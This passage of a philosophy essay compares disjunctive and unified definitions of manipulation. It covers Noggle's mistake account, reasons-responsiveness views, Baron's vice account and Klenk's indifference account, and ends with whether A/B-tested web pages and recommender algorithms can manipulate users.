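But an ordinary "or" doesn't require a choice among the conditions. If David's ulterior motive meets any of the four, the definition counts him as a manipulator in both versions. Cohen has found a false positive. His complaint does have force once someone tries to repair the definition, since they would have to specify when an ulterior motive matters. He doubts that anyone could do this without already knowing how to recognize manipulation.

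### Qualifying the disjuncts

Rudinow repaired his first definition in this way. Its pressure condition covered cases that were not manipulation, so he narrowed it to pressure directed at a weakness. This appears to exclude the case of the customer at the used-car lot, who relies only on the seller's ordinary wish to make a sale.

How much it achieves depends on what counts as a weakness. Greenspan points out that manipulators often exploit traits the target is right to value, such as politeness, sympathy and a sense of responsibility, and that they might exploit any of the standard virtues. In one of her examples, a department puts a woman known for her high academic standards in charge of a tenure committee because her colleagues want to reject the candidate but don't want to be seen criticizing the candidate themselves. It would be strange to call high standards a weakness. If the word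 covers anything about a person that makes the influence likely to work, then the car seller's need for a sale is a weakness too, and the customer again counts as a manipulator.

Bypassing reason also needs a qualification before it counts as manipulation, though the qualification looks different. Mandava and Millum discuss a research center in Ghana whose earlier projects had improved local people's health, so residents assumed anything it proposed was good for them. A new researcher might stress his connection with the center to recruit them. If his study resembles the center's other work, their trust is a sensible shortcut, and he does nothing wrong in relying on it. If he only wants publications, and the study is unlikely to help anyone there, he is manipulating them. People agree without much examination in both cases, so the difference seems to be whether relying on their trust makes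 their decision worse.

The qualifier "makes the decision worse" looks promising for the whole list. It excludes the trusted friend, the graphic warning and the bargaining customer, whose offer the seller can weigh perfectly well, and it clearly includes lies. But if one qualifier repairs every disjunct, the list seems unnecessary. One could simply define manipulation as influence that makes the target's decision-making worse, which would turn the disjunctive account into a unified one. Sher's definition already has this structure, because both of his disjuncts require that the influence undermine the audience's normal decision-making.

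Mandava and Millum also come close to it. Late in their paper, they describe all three kinds of manipulation as ways of making people's decision-making worse. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that John's decision to pay for dinner "may be perfectly reasonable". On their account, Peter wronged John by deceiving him into it. To cover John's case, they have to appeal to illegitimate influence, which includes much besides manipulation.

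Alternatively, each disjunct could have its own qualifier. Pressure might count only if it targets a weakness, bypassing reason only if it happens where people expect to deliberate, and trickery only if it relies on more than the general habit of believing what strangers say. These qualifiers are reasonable, and together they could exclude most of the cases that the list wrongly counts as manipulation. But then it is unclear why the list has these entries and no others. Mandava and Millum can explain why their list includes offers so tempting that people accept them against their better judgment: such offers get people to act on desires that they would reject on reflection. Someone with only a list would have no reason to include or exclude such offers.

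This is more than a worry about tidiness, because people disagree about particular cases. Suppose I want Sebastian to donate to my favorite charity. He has no interest in it, but he will give something if I ask him in front of his colleagues. Mandava and Millum say that this isn't manipulative if I wait until he is in the break room anyway, but that it would be if I lured him there with a false promise of free cake. Greenspan, however, objects to a similar case, in which someone forces a colleague to decline an annoying task in the middle of a faculty meeting. Both accounts give some explanation of what makes influence objectionable, so we can at least see what the disagreement is about. Someone whose only argument was that public embarrassment is, or isn't, on the list could not take part in the discussion.

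The disjunctivist can reply that not every shared qualifier is a common factor. "Illegitimate", for example, applies equally to armed robbery, and on Mandava and Millum's own account, manipulation shares disrespect for autonomy with coercion. So the disjunctivist can accept such a qualifier and still deny that manipulation has a nature of its own. This reply works against moral qualifiers, which tend to be broad. It works less well against "makes the decision worse", which would explain a good deal if it applied to every case. The disjunctivist has to examine the cases to find out whether it does, because the form of the definition doesn't settle the question.

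Some perfectly good concepts are lists whose purpose determines what belongs on them. In baseball, a strike is a pitch that the batter swings at and misses, lets go through the strike zone, or, usually, hits foul. Nobody looks for the inner nature of strikes, because the purpose of the rule explains why all of these count against the batter. Mandava and Millum's list is defensible in much the same way, because it is meant to show researchers how not to recruit people. But no written rules define the everyday concept of manipulation, so a disjunctivist about that concept would have to say what purpose the list serves. If the purpose is to collect the objectionable ways of influencing people short of coercion, the account again depends on the qualifier "objectionable".

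The disjunctivist can also point out that supposedly unified accounts are full of "ors". The trickery account, for example, covers faulty beliefs, desires, emotions and patterns of attention. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes the leading rival to his own view as a disjunctive analysis, on which manipulators violate one of several distinct types of norm, and an account with separate norms for belief, desire and emotion would seem to fit that description. The disjunctivist is right that we shouldn't judge a definition by its grammar, but a defender of the trickery account can say what the four items have in common, which is that the target ends up with a state that is faulty by that state's own standards. "Faulty" may mean something different for a belief than for a desire, in which case the unity is an illusion, but the defender has at least proposed what connects the items,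 which the definition "trickery or pressure" does not do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia holds that we should accept two irreducibly different forms of manipulation only reluctantly, after a good-faith search for what they share. A disjunctivist may ask why, since one word often covers unrelated things. I think the reason is that people handle unfamiliar cases well. Someone who has never heard of the malingerer can usually see at once that Smith has manipulated the policeman, and then that he has manipulated the psychiatrist too, without consulting a list of manipulative tactics. This suggests that people are responding to some feature of the cases, though it could be two features rather than one.

 

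Chemists could analyze samples of jade to show that it is two minerals. No comparable test exists for manipulation, so the case for two kinds depends on how well the proposed common factors fit particular examples.

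## The unified view that manipulation makes its target go wrong

Robert Noggle has argued since 1996 that manipulation has a common factor, which is that the manipulator makes the target go wrong in some way. At first, he took going wrong to mean having a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the standard for states of that kind. In 2020 he widened it to include choosing against one's own judgement, hoping to cover tactics such as nagging and peer pressure.

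### Levers and their ideal settings

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle compares belief, desire and emotion to levers inside a person, each with an ideal setting. Acting manipulatively means trying to move a lever away from that setting. Few people's levers are ideal to begin with, so trying to move one even further away also counts.

Beliefs should be true, so an ordinary lie counts as manipulation. People should attend only to facts relevant to the matter at hand, which explains what is wrong with red herrings, which are often true, and with hiding important facts among many irrelevant ones. A desire should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Conditioning can produce a desire that doesn't. If the story about Skinner is right, he came to want to move towards the door without thinking he had any reason to. Emotions should fit the facts and make things stand out in proportion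 to their importance.

This last requirement gives Noggle an account of sulking, which can look like pure pressure. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel chose last time. He sulks anyway, because he wants Chinese food and she wants Lebanese. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so he doesn't need to change any of her beliefs. He plays on her sympathy so that she gives his preference too much weight on an evening when hers should count for more. If that is why Gretel gives in, her deliberation has gone wrong, but this is less clear if she gives in only to avoid a miserable dinner.

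On this view, whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether it pushes the target toward going wrong, not on the method used. So a psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs is providing therapy. Someone who vividly describes starving children to make a listener care about them as much as the speaker thinks the listener should is using moral persuasion.

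### Whose ideals?

People disagree about how angry or worried someone ought to be. If manipulation moves people away from an ideal, we need a standard for what that ideal is. Noggle considers an objective standard, the target's standard and the manipulator's, and chooses the manipulator's.

One of his reasons is a parallel with lying. A person who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Likewise, Iago acts manipulatively because he thinks that Othello has no grounds for jealousy. A friend who shared Othello's suspicion and voiced it would be mistaken but not manipulative. The other reason is practical. There is little point in forbidding people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it, and influencers can be sure of what they themselves consider ideal for the other person.

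This choice has an awkward consequence, which Noggle openly accepts. A racist who stirs up racial fear that he sincerely thinks appropriate does not manipulate anyone, though Noggle adds that the racist may be worse than a manipulator. When Gillian Brock raised the case of a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion, Noggle replied that such a person is no more a manipulator than a sincere believer in a flat earth is a liar.

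Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, thinks Noggle's account wrongly excludes some manipulators. He imagines a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. The principal believes she ought to be fearful and unthinkingly obedient, so by his own standards he is improving her state of mind. A more extreme character, Egon, thinks other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal when they serve him. He deceives people and plays on their feelings whenever it suits him, yet on Noggle's account he seems never to manipulate anyone. The more self-centred an influencer's idea of what is good for others, the harder it is for him to count as a manipulator, which seems backwards.

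Noggle's partial reply is that only the application of the norms depends on the influencer. The account itself includes the norm that beliefs should be true, whatever Egon thinks of it, so he does manipulate when he plants a belief he thinks is false. But this reply doesn't cover the principal's case, because the account has no equally firm norm for how frightened a student should be.

Werner also argues that the account can wrongly count an act as manipulation. Suppose the principal, out of professional habit, is more helpful and respectful to the student than he thinks he should be. By his own standards, he is leading her astray. Noggle can answer that manipulation requires an attempt to lead someone astray. The principal may know that his helpfulness will take the student away from what he considers her proper place, but he isn't being helpful in order to do that.

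A further objection, from Werner, is that Noggle's definition gives unclear guidance to people who want to avoid manipulating others. They must ask what they consider ideal for the other person. If they imagine themselves, unchanged, in the other's position, they may learn little about what is good for someone with different needs and values, but if they take on all the other's values, they are no longer consulting their own ideals. The definition doesn't tell them where between these extremes to stop. This weakens one of Noggle's main reasons for choosing the influencer's standard, which was that people could apply it to themselves.

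According to Werner, Noggle later proposed using the influencer's standard to decide whether a person is guilty of acting manipulatively, and objective standards for questions of public policy, such as whether doctors should use nudges. This division is sensible in practice, but it means the account now uses two kinds of standard instead of one.

### Pressure as a route to akrasia

Neither trickery nor pressure covers every case, but Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argued that the two are one phenomenon. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

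1. All manipulation is either trickery or pressure.
2. Trickery works by getting the target to adopt a faulty mental state.
3. Adopting a faulty mental state is a mistake.
4. Manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against his or her own judgement of what is best.
5. Acting akratically is a mistake.
6. Therefore, all manipulation works by getting the target to make a mistake.

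Noggle defends the full theory, which he calls the mistake account, in his 2025 book *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*.

Premise 1 excludes the case of the psychiatrist who has to admit Smith to the hospital, because the psychiatrist makes no mistake in doing so. Noggle was already unwilling in 1996 to call this manipulation. He compared cornering people in this way to herding cattle, and manipulating them to riding a horse.

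The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which has some plausibility. When Cody says "Your money or your life," Valerie makes no mistake in handing over her purse. Giving in to a nagging child often is a mistake. If the child wants something that is bad for him, another week of whining is usually worth putting up with, and parents who give in often think so even as they do it. Akrasia would then distinguish manipulative pressure from coercion, and also from the library's fine and the haggling over a used car, since the borrower and the seller both do what they think best.

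Noggle's theory already covered akrasia in *Manipulative Actions*, which describes temptation as trying to make a person's strongest desire differ from what that person thinks there is most reason to do. Noggle's example is Satan reminding the fasting Christ that he could turn the stones into bread. The 2020 argument extends this idea to pressure, on which a nagging child also tempts his parents with the prospect of quiet.

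### Two parents and a phone

Leo, who is fourteen, asks for a new phone every evening for two weeks, in much the same words each time. In one version, his parent is Nora, who thinks that he should wait a year and that it's worth putting up with a few more weeks of complaints. On the fifteenth evening she is tired, and she orders the phone while still thinking that she shouldn't. In the other version, his parent is Ben, who would slightly prefer Leo to wait but decides that peace is worth the price of a phone. He orders it and has no regrets.

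Let *v* be how much better the parent thinks refusing would be if Leo took no for an answer, and let *c* be how bad the parent expects further nagging to be. The parent still thinks refusing is best as long as *v* is greater than *c*. Suppose *c* is 6 for both parents, while *v* is 10 for Nora and 4 for Ben. Nora gives in even though *v* exceeds *c*, so she acts akratically. Ben gives in because *c* exceeds *v*, so he does what he thinks best.

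Leo behaved the same way towards Nora and Ben. If he manipulated Ben too, premise 4 is false, because the pressure on Ben worked without akrasia. Noggle could look for another mistake in Ben's thinking. Perhaps Ben overestimates how long Leo would keep it up, or forgets that giving in will teach Leo to nag. Michael Cholbi has suggested that manipulation may wear down people's self-control until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, and something like that could have happened to Ben without his noticing. Real parents often make such mistakes, which may be why premise 4 seems so natural. But a parent could make none of them and still decide to buy the phone.

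Noggle could instead say that Leo did not manipulate Ben, who struck a rather poor bargain with a tiresome negotiator. This answer is reasonable, and some people will share the judgement behind it, but it has an odd result. If Leo nagged more unpleasantly, so that *c* rose to 12, Nora would be right by her own standards to give in. Making himself harder to live with would then mean that Leo was no longer manipulating her, though he would still be far from coercing her.

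Perhaps Leo acts manipulatively towards both parents but succeeds in manipulating only Nora, just as an unbelieved lie is still a lie. The 2020 paper does define manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. But Leo is trying to get a phone. Even if nagging works only on parents who act against their judgement, it doesn't follow that he is trying to make them do so. An angler's bait works only if the fish is hungry, but the angler isn't trying to make the fish hungry. Leo would be just as pleased if his parents decided that peace was worth the money.

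Noggle avoids this difficulty when he summarizes his theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He describes manipulation as influence that *operates* by inducing a mistake, whatever the manipulator had in mind. On that wording, Leo manipulates Nora but not Ben. Leaving Ben out matters little, since he is a borderline case. But the wording also leaves out Tonya if she gives in to Irving's sincere threat because the friendship matters more to her than her plan, since she then acts as reasonably as Ben does. This omission is more serious because emotional blackmail is one of the tactics that a theory of manipulation most needs to cover.

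In the same entry, Noggle concedes that it remains to be seen whether his claim about akrasia will convince people, and cites Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book on this point. Gabriel De Marco and Ben Davies have edited an exchange for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, scheduled for September 2026, in which Noggle and Cohen present their views and reply to each other. Commentaries by four other philosophers are due in March 2027.

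### Targets who seem to make no mistake

Klenk gives several more cases in which the target seems to do nothing wrong. He uses them against the 1996 account, but they are just as useful for testing the later one.

Two of them involve pressure. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Taylor hates drinking but joins in at his fraternity house because he needs the cheap room. Carola isn't acting against her better judgement, since eating a bad lunch is worth it to keep Mark from hurting himself. Noggle could say that Mark's threat is coercion because it is too strong for Carola to reasonably resist. That may be right, but if Mark threatened only to sulk for the afternoon, the pressure would be much milder and eating the lunch might still be sensible. Taylor is in Ben's position if the room is worth drinking for, and in Nora's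 if it isn't.

In two other cases, the manipulator relies on the target's good sense. One politician makes sexist remarks because he expects the opposition's angry response to rally his own supporters. Another, who cares nothing for the environment, wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting it. It is reasonable for the opposition to be angry and for the voters to accept a good argument. Klenk considers whether the voters break a norm against acting on insincere influence, but objects that this would nearly define manipulation as getting people to break a norm against being manipulated.

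Noggle has a more direct reply. The voters presumably think that the candidate cares about the environment, and they are wrong. Her real attitude bears on what she will do in office, so they have an ordinary false belief about something relevant. Bělohrad's *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* gives a general defence of Noggle along these lines. The opposition may likewise mistake the sexist remarks, which are bait, for a blunder. The reply fails if the opposition see what the politician is doing and protest anyway because they think silence would be worse, since they have then made no mistake. But in that case it is also less obvious that he has manipulated them.

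Klenk's remaining case is a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where students will notice it and take it. Klenk thinks this is manipulative, but that the manager wants the students to eat well, and that any poor grounds for their choices are a side effect. "Side effect" seems wrong, because the arrangement works only through the tendency of position to affect what students choose, and the manager is using that tendency as a means. But he need not think of it as a fault in them, and may regard the arrangement as a helpful reminder. Noggle would then have to say that he isn't acting manipulatively, but that he would be if he thought the students were choosing for silly reasons and was happy to take advantage of it. Whether this distinction is welcome or too fine depends on how much the manager's opinion of the students should matter.

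### Is a mistake one thing or two?

Even if every manipulated person makes a mistake, the mistake account may only be the disjunctive account under a new name. Noggle classes both faulty mental states and akratic choices as mistakes, but someone could equally well class jadeite and nephrite, two different minerals, as green carving stones. Klenk had already called the 1996 version disjunctive, and adding akrasia strengthens that objection.

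If "mistake" means any mistake, the account covers too much. A spectator who coughs during a golfer's swing may get her to make a mistake, but he hasn't manipulated her. Counting only faulty states and akratic choices as mistakes would exclude this case, but it would turn the account back into a two-item list, and we would need to know why the list contains these mistakes and not slips of the hand.

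Noggle's best answer is probably to describe how a decision works. To decide well, a person has to form a sound judgement about what to do and then act on it. False beliefs, misplaced emotions and distracted attention spoil the judgement, and akrasia keeps the person from acting on it. These are different failures of one process, and together they cover the main ways it can fail. The golfer's decision was fine, and only her swing went wrong. This explains why both items are on the list and clumsiness isn't, which the maxim "trickery or pressure" didn't explain. The list is also better unified than jade is, because chemistry gives no reason to expect that a stone called jade will be one of exactly those two minerals.

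On the 1996 account, the manipulator's standards determine whether a belief or an emotion is faulty, whereas a choice is akratic when it conflicts with the target's own judgement. Werner observes that the mistake account seems neutral about whose perspective identifies a mistake, although Noggle presents it as an extension of his earlier view. The account would be consistent if the manipulator's beliefs settled both matters, so that he manipulates when he tries to produce what he takes to be a faulty state or an akratic choice. But then Leo is a problem again, because he has no view about whether his parents are acting akratically and doesn't care.

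Noggle thinks a theory of manipulation should identify a common factor, and his account does best at explaining why the cases belong together. Gaslighters and guilt-trippers both get people to decide badly, and it makes sense that people would want one word for that.

The view does fairly well at excluding other kinds of influence, such as coercion, fines, haggling, therapy and honest bad advice. But it includes flat lies, since Noggle treats every lie as manipulation. Those who share Cohen's judgement about the man who says "No clue!" will consider that a false positive.

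The view's weak point is that it fails to cover some cases of manipulation. Tonya, Carola, Ben and the psychiatrist all respond sensibly to a situation that someone else has made worse. Calling them mistaken would require a standard on which giving in to this kind of pressure is a mistake however bad the consequences of resisting. A person might hold such a standard out of self-respect, but then giving in is a mistake because the pressure is wrong, so the mistake doesn't explain what makes the pressure manipulative.

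### Failing to respond to reasons

If cases of manipulation are unified by something in the target's process of deciding, a simpler theory might describe the damage to that process directly. Noggle allows that his account can be restated in terms of tracking reasons, and several philosophers have started from that idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains the key formulations. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Moti Gorin described it in 2018 as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Massimo Renzo proposed in 2025 that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. People can fall short by not doing what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong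 reason.

Trickery is easy to explain in these terms. Iago makes a handkerchief look like proof of adultery, so Othello responds to a reason that he doesn't have. Pressure like that on Nora also fits, since she sees that she has most reason to refuse but doesn't refuse. The theorist needs no separate premise about akrasia, because akrasia is one way of failing to respond to reasons.

Renzo's second way of falling short helps explain cases of manipulation that have good outcomes. Gorin describes a severely depressed patient who finds it hard to make the choice that her own considered judgement supports. Her doctor words the options so that a common bias leads her to make it. Gorin counts this as manipulation, although the patient chooses what she has reason to choose and so has not obviously made a mistake. Renzo can explain why it is manipulation, since she chose because of the wording rather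 than the merits of the treatment. He can say the same about students who eat salad because it is at eye level, provided that the manager intended them to choose it for that reason.

Ben's case is as difficult for this theory as it was for Noggle's. Once the nagging has begun, peace and quiet is a real consideration, and Ben gives it the weight it deserves. One could reply that he still acts for the wrong reason, because he should decide about the phone by asking whether Leo ought to have one. But if a reason doesn't count when someone creates it in order to influence you, then a borrower who returns a book to avoid a fine also acts for the wrong reason. The theory could distinguish Leo's nagging from the library's fine by excluding only reasons that someone has created *illegitimately*, but it would then depend on a moral judgement about nagging.

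A more general difficulty is that philosophers use "reason" in several senses. Some mean what counts in favour of an action given all the facts, and others mean what counts in favour of it from the agent's point of view. Some accounts give moral reasons special weight, while others include only the person's interests. We can't tell what a theory implies about many cases until we know which sense it uses.

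The table compares two of these senses for a version of the interrogation example in which the terrorist reveals the bomb's location out of guilt while still thinking she ought to keep silent.

| Case | Fails to respond to reasons as the target sees them? | Fails to respond to reasons given by the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Othello turns on Desdemona | No, once he believes Iago | Yes |
| Jacques ends his life after hearing his cousin's arguments | No | Yes, if life without God is worth living |
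| The terrorist talks | Yes | No |
| Nora buys the phone | Yes | Yes, if Leo really should wait |
| Ben buys the phone | No | No, if he has judged the price correctly |

A theory based only on the target's point of view excludes Othello, who is one of the clearest cases of manipulation. A theory based only on the facts excludes the terrorist, because her guilt leads her to do what she ought to do. Renzo could still count her as manipulated if guilt is the wrong reason for talking, but guilt seems a very appropriate response to having planted a bomb. Counting either kind of failure would cover everyone except Ben, but it would make the theory disjunctive, and its appeal was that it was unified.

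Hanna prefers objective standards, so the peculiar ideals of Egon and the racist principal don't create a problem for his view. But Werner points out that on an objective view, one person could manipulate another by moving her towards an attitude that both sincerely consider ideal after careful reflection, even though this sounds more like a shared error than manipulation.

Hanna and Renzo both look for damage to the target's deliberation, whereas Gorin asks whether the influence tracks reasons. It may fail to do so even when the target reasons perfectly. James, who gave Jacques the arguments against God's existence, would have argued for God's existence just as readily if that had been the way to get the inheritance. The candidate who praises the environment would have praised coal to different voters. Gorin can count both as manipulators without finding any fault in Jacques's or the voters'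 reasoning.

This seems to handle Leo's case correctly, since he would have nagged for the phone whether or not there was a good reason for him to have it. On this view he manipulates both parents, because what matters is how he chose to influence them, not how they came to give in. But the nagging gave Ben a reason to buy the phone, as Leo intended. Gorin's definition covers Ben's case only if reasons of that sort don't count, and the library's fine works by creating the same sort of reason.

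## The unified view that the common factor lies in the manipulator

Leo and James each chose a method only because it would work. They have this in common even if Leo's nagging and James's powerful arguments share nothing as influences, and even if Ben and Jacques reasoned perfectly well in response. Some philosophers define manipulation entirely by facts of this kind. Careless driving is a similar category. Texting at the wheel, speeding past a school and driving without one's glasses are very different acts, but people class them together because of the driver's attitude to other people's safety.

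Claudia Mills defined manipulation in 1995 as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, but a remark in the same paper suggests that the common factor lies in the manipulator. She wrote that manipulators treat reasons as causal levers. They care about what a reason will get someone to do, not whether it justifies doing it, so a bad reason is as useful to them as a good one if it works. Mills's levers are the reasons the manipulator offers, whereas Noggle's are the target's own mental states. Since Mills's remark doesn't require those reasons to be bad, it fits James, whose arguments were good, better than her definition does. But it doesn't cover people who offer no reasons, such as the seller who bakes cookies before an open house.

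### A vice of steering people too much

In *Manipulativeness* (2003), the philosopher Marcia Baron looked for the fault in the manipulator's character. Aristotle thought that a virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Baron treats manipulativeness as one such vice, concerning how much, how, when and for what ends people try to influence others. Manipulative people steer others too much, while people at the opposite extreme keep quiet when their advice would help, or let a drunken guest drive home.

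This view puts nags and liars in one class without requiring their tactics to be alike. However, it also includes people who aren't manipulators. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, coercion is an excess of influence too. A man also exerts too much influence if he keeps giving his sister sound arguments for selling her house after she has told him that the decision is hers and that she doesn't want to hear them, but he isn't manipulating her.

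Baron could reply that excess, for Aristotle, includes acting in the wrong way as well as acting too often, and that manipulators go wrong in *how* they influence people. That is probably true, but a definition of manipulation should specify which ways of influencing people are manipulative, and this reply leaves that open.

Justified manipulation is a further problem for Baron's account. If the interrogator is right to play on the terrorist's guilt, he does not go to excess, because the right amount of influence is whatever the situation calls for, but he still manipulates her. Baron accepts that manipulation is sometimes justified, so she is better read as describing the fault behind much manipulation than as defining manipulation.

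### How much a manipulator must intend

Baron discusses the manipulator's state of mind further in *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014). Mens rea is the legal term for the guilty mind that a crime requires. On her view, manipulators must intend to get the other person to do something, but they need not intend to mislead or pressure anyone. Recklessness about the means is enough. A man set on keeping his partner at home may sulk, flatter and exaggerate without ever deciding to distort her judgement, because he pays no attention to how he gets her to stay.

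Kate Manne, also writing in 2014, described a woman whose intentions are even less clear. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her little attention, and the presents make them feel guilty. Joan does not consciously plan this, but Manne thinks she acts manipulatively all the same.

Two different women could fit this description. One is generous, and her relatives feel guilty because they have neglected her. She can't be a manipulator, or else any kindness to a neglectful person would be manipulation. The other sends bigger presents after a missed birthday, calls to ask whether they have arrived, and loses interest in giving once the relatives start to visit. Her giving depends so closely on its effects that she probably aims to win attention, even if she would sincerely deny it. Manne's judgement is convincing about this second woman. So Joan's case supports the claim that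 people can manipulate without knowing it, but it doesn't show that they can manipulate without an aim.

The second Joan is also a slight problem for Baron. In criminal law, reckless people are usually aware of a risk and ignore it, whereas negligent people fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. If Joan has never noticed her relatives' guilt, she is negligent rather than reckless. Klenk, who cites both Baron and Manne in his draft *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls manipulators in general "negligent".

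### Indifference to revealing reasons

The most developed account of this kind is Klenk's own. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, states it as two conditions. A person *M* acts manipulatively towards a person *S* if and only if:

- *M* aims for *S* to do, think or feel something by means of some method, and
- *M* disregards whether that method reveals to *S* whatever reasons *S* may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

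The first condition excludes accidental influence, such as that of a very tall man who intimidates people by walking into a room. The second is about why the influencer chose one method over another. In Klenk's later work, this condition is met when the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice. Rick, the charity worker, also wants something from Valerie, but he chooses his words because they will help her see why she should give.

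In Klenk's draft, revealing a reason means making people more likely to act on their reasons because they recognise them. Arguments can do this, and so can pictures or displays of emotion. A tobacco warning designed to make smokers appreciate a danger passes the test, even though it works through fear. Caring about the other person's reasons in a general way isn't enough. Parents who turn putting on a coat into a race know that their small child has good reason to wear it, but they choose the race because it works. On this account they manipulate the child, though Klenk suspects that parents often do nothing wrong in such cases.

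Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness", then "negligence" in the draft, and now calls it "indifference". Klenk (2024) explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators plan every word. Iago takes great care over what he tells Othello, but whether it will show Othello a genuine reason doesn't affect what he says. Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

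The later wording of the test for indifference is better than the draft's because it depends on why the influencer chose a method, rather than on what they would have done otherwise. The draft proposes that if a method had not revealed reasons, a non-manipulator would have chosen a different one. This doesn't distinguish manipulators from non-manipulators if the target is Mr Spock, the relentlessly logical *Star Trek* character, and only written proofs can influence him. A manipulator who wanted something from Spock would also drop any method that revealed no reasons, because it wouldn't work. Klenk adds a second requirement to deal with Spock, that the chosen method would reveal reasons, but the manipulator's proofs meet that one too. The later wording distinguishes a manipulator who gives Spock a proof because it will move him from a persuader who gives him the same proof because it will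 show him something.

### A lie, peer pressure and the cookies again

A fraudster texts a mother, pretending to be her child in trouble and in need of money. Noggle thinks this is manipulation because the fraudster tries to give her a false belief. Klenk replies that few fraudsters care about deceiving as such. They want the money, and would use some other method if it paid better. This is true, but they can still intend to deceive. Someone who takes the train to Paris intends to take the train, even if he would have flown had that been cheaper. Klenk needs only the more modest point that some people who don't deceive anyone share the fraudster's readiness to use whatever works.

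The adolescents who get a boy to smoke by threatening to drop him fit this description. He isn't deceived and may not be making a mistake, but they chose the threat because it would work, not to show him anything in favour of cigarettes. The same is true of Leo, with both Ben and Nora, and of Irving when he sincerely warns Tonya that he will end their friendship. Noggle's mistake account had most trouble with these cases, so covering them is a considerable advantage of this view.

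In a case Klenk borrows from Barnhill, an agent showing a house bakes cookies, and the buyers know why. Klenk uses the case to show that manipulation need not be hidden. His account classifies it as manipulation because the agent chose the smell for its effect on offers, not to tell buyers anything about the house.

But Barnhill's bakery worker, whom she doesn't count as manipulative, also chose the smell because it brings people in. If that was his only reason, he is just as indifferent as the seller, and Klenk has to call them both manipulators. The difference seems to be that the smell of cookies is informative about a bakery but not about a house, which is a fact about the influence rather than the baker's attitude.

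Klenk may be willing to accept this, because he thinks that people can be manipulated even with accurate information. Several writers worry that companies could manipulate people by disclosing the factors behind an algorithm's output. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) argues that the indifference view explains this worry better than a rival he calls the vulnerability view. Suppose a bank publishes an accurate account of how it scores loan applications, purely because customers who read such accounts complain less. Customers may be sensible to find the account reassuring, so if the bank is manipulating them, the fault must lie in its reason for publishing it.

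### Manipulation that nobody planned

Website owners often compare two versions of a page by showing each to some visitors and counting the sales, a method called A/B testing. Some software then installs the winning version automatically. Suppose that, out of a thousand visitors to each version, 30 subscribe when the page has a clear "No thanks" button and 45 subscribe when the button is almost invisible. The software installs the second version. The owner wanted more subscribers but never thought of hiding the button.

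Klenk thinks someone like this owner acts manipulatively because she doesn't care how her page wins people over. Noggle's original account doesn't count her as manipulative, since she isn't trying to lead anyone astray. Klenk says the mistake account has the same problem, and he is right about the 2020 version. But Noggle's more recent wording doesn't require an attempt, and visitors who overlook the button are making a mistake. So the case supports Klenk's view less than he suggests.

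To cover systems that may have no aims of their own, Klenk reads the first condition in terms of functions. A feature has a function in this sense if its effect on people explains why it is there. A subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel, which web designers call a "roach motel", has the function of locking subscribers in, whether or not any particular person set out to do that. Likewise, a video site's "watch next" suggestions have the function of keeping people watching, and the system selects them without regard to whether they show anyone a reason to watch. Klenk had already argued in 2020 that some algorithms that choose what people see on social media are manipulative for this reason.

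When people say that an algorithm manipulated them, they may only be speaking *as if* it had, just as we say that a car refuses to start. Klenk mentions this possibility in connection with the philosopher Sven Nyholm. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and colleagues (2024) argue that the claim can be literally true. They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that users will find interesting. It learns to show them far-right propaganda next to advertisements for guns, because users keep watching whether they like the propaganda or are horrified by it. The engineer never foresaw this, so it is hard to say that he was manipulating anybody.

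A definition that doesn't mention intentions risks counting too much as manipulation, as Pepp and colleagues show with a man called Daniel. Three months sober, he sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he is suddenly desperate for a drink. The stranger's looks have bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add a condition. A feature manipulates people only if it tends to influence them by bypassing their rational decision-making *and* this tendency partly explains why the feature is there. This excludes Daniel's case, because the tendency doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way. It still includes the propaganda, which appears in the feed partly because it keeps people watching more than they would rationally choose to.

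This resembles Klenk's account, since both depend on why an influence is there, but the two give different answers in many cases. Suppose that a third version of the subscription page, with an honest table of prices, wins 60 subscribers and the software installs that one instead. The software still chose the page by counting sales, so the page is still manipulative on Klenk's account. It isn't manipulative on the account of Pepp and colleagues, because a table of prices doesn't bypass anyone's reason, and this is the better result. But they also have to leave out Leo's nagging, at least with Ben, who thinks the matter through, and Klenk's account handles that case better.

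If Klenk is right about people, we also have less need to say that machines themselves manipulate. A company that tells a system to maximise viewing time and doesn't care how is indifferent in the same way as the website owner. We can call the company the manipulator, and treat talk of a manipulative algorithm as a loose way of saying so. This explanation doesn't cover cases in which everyone involved took reasonable care and the system still ended up exploiting its users. Pepp and colleagues' engineer may be an example, since he wanted to show people things that interested them.

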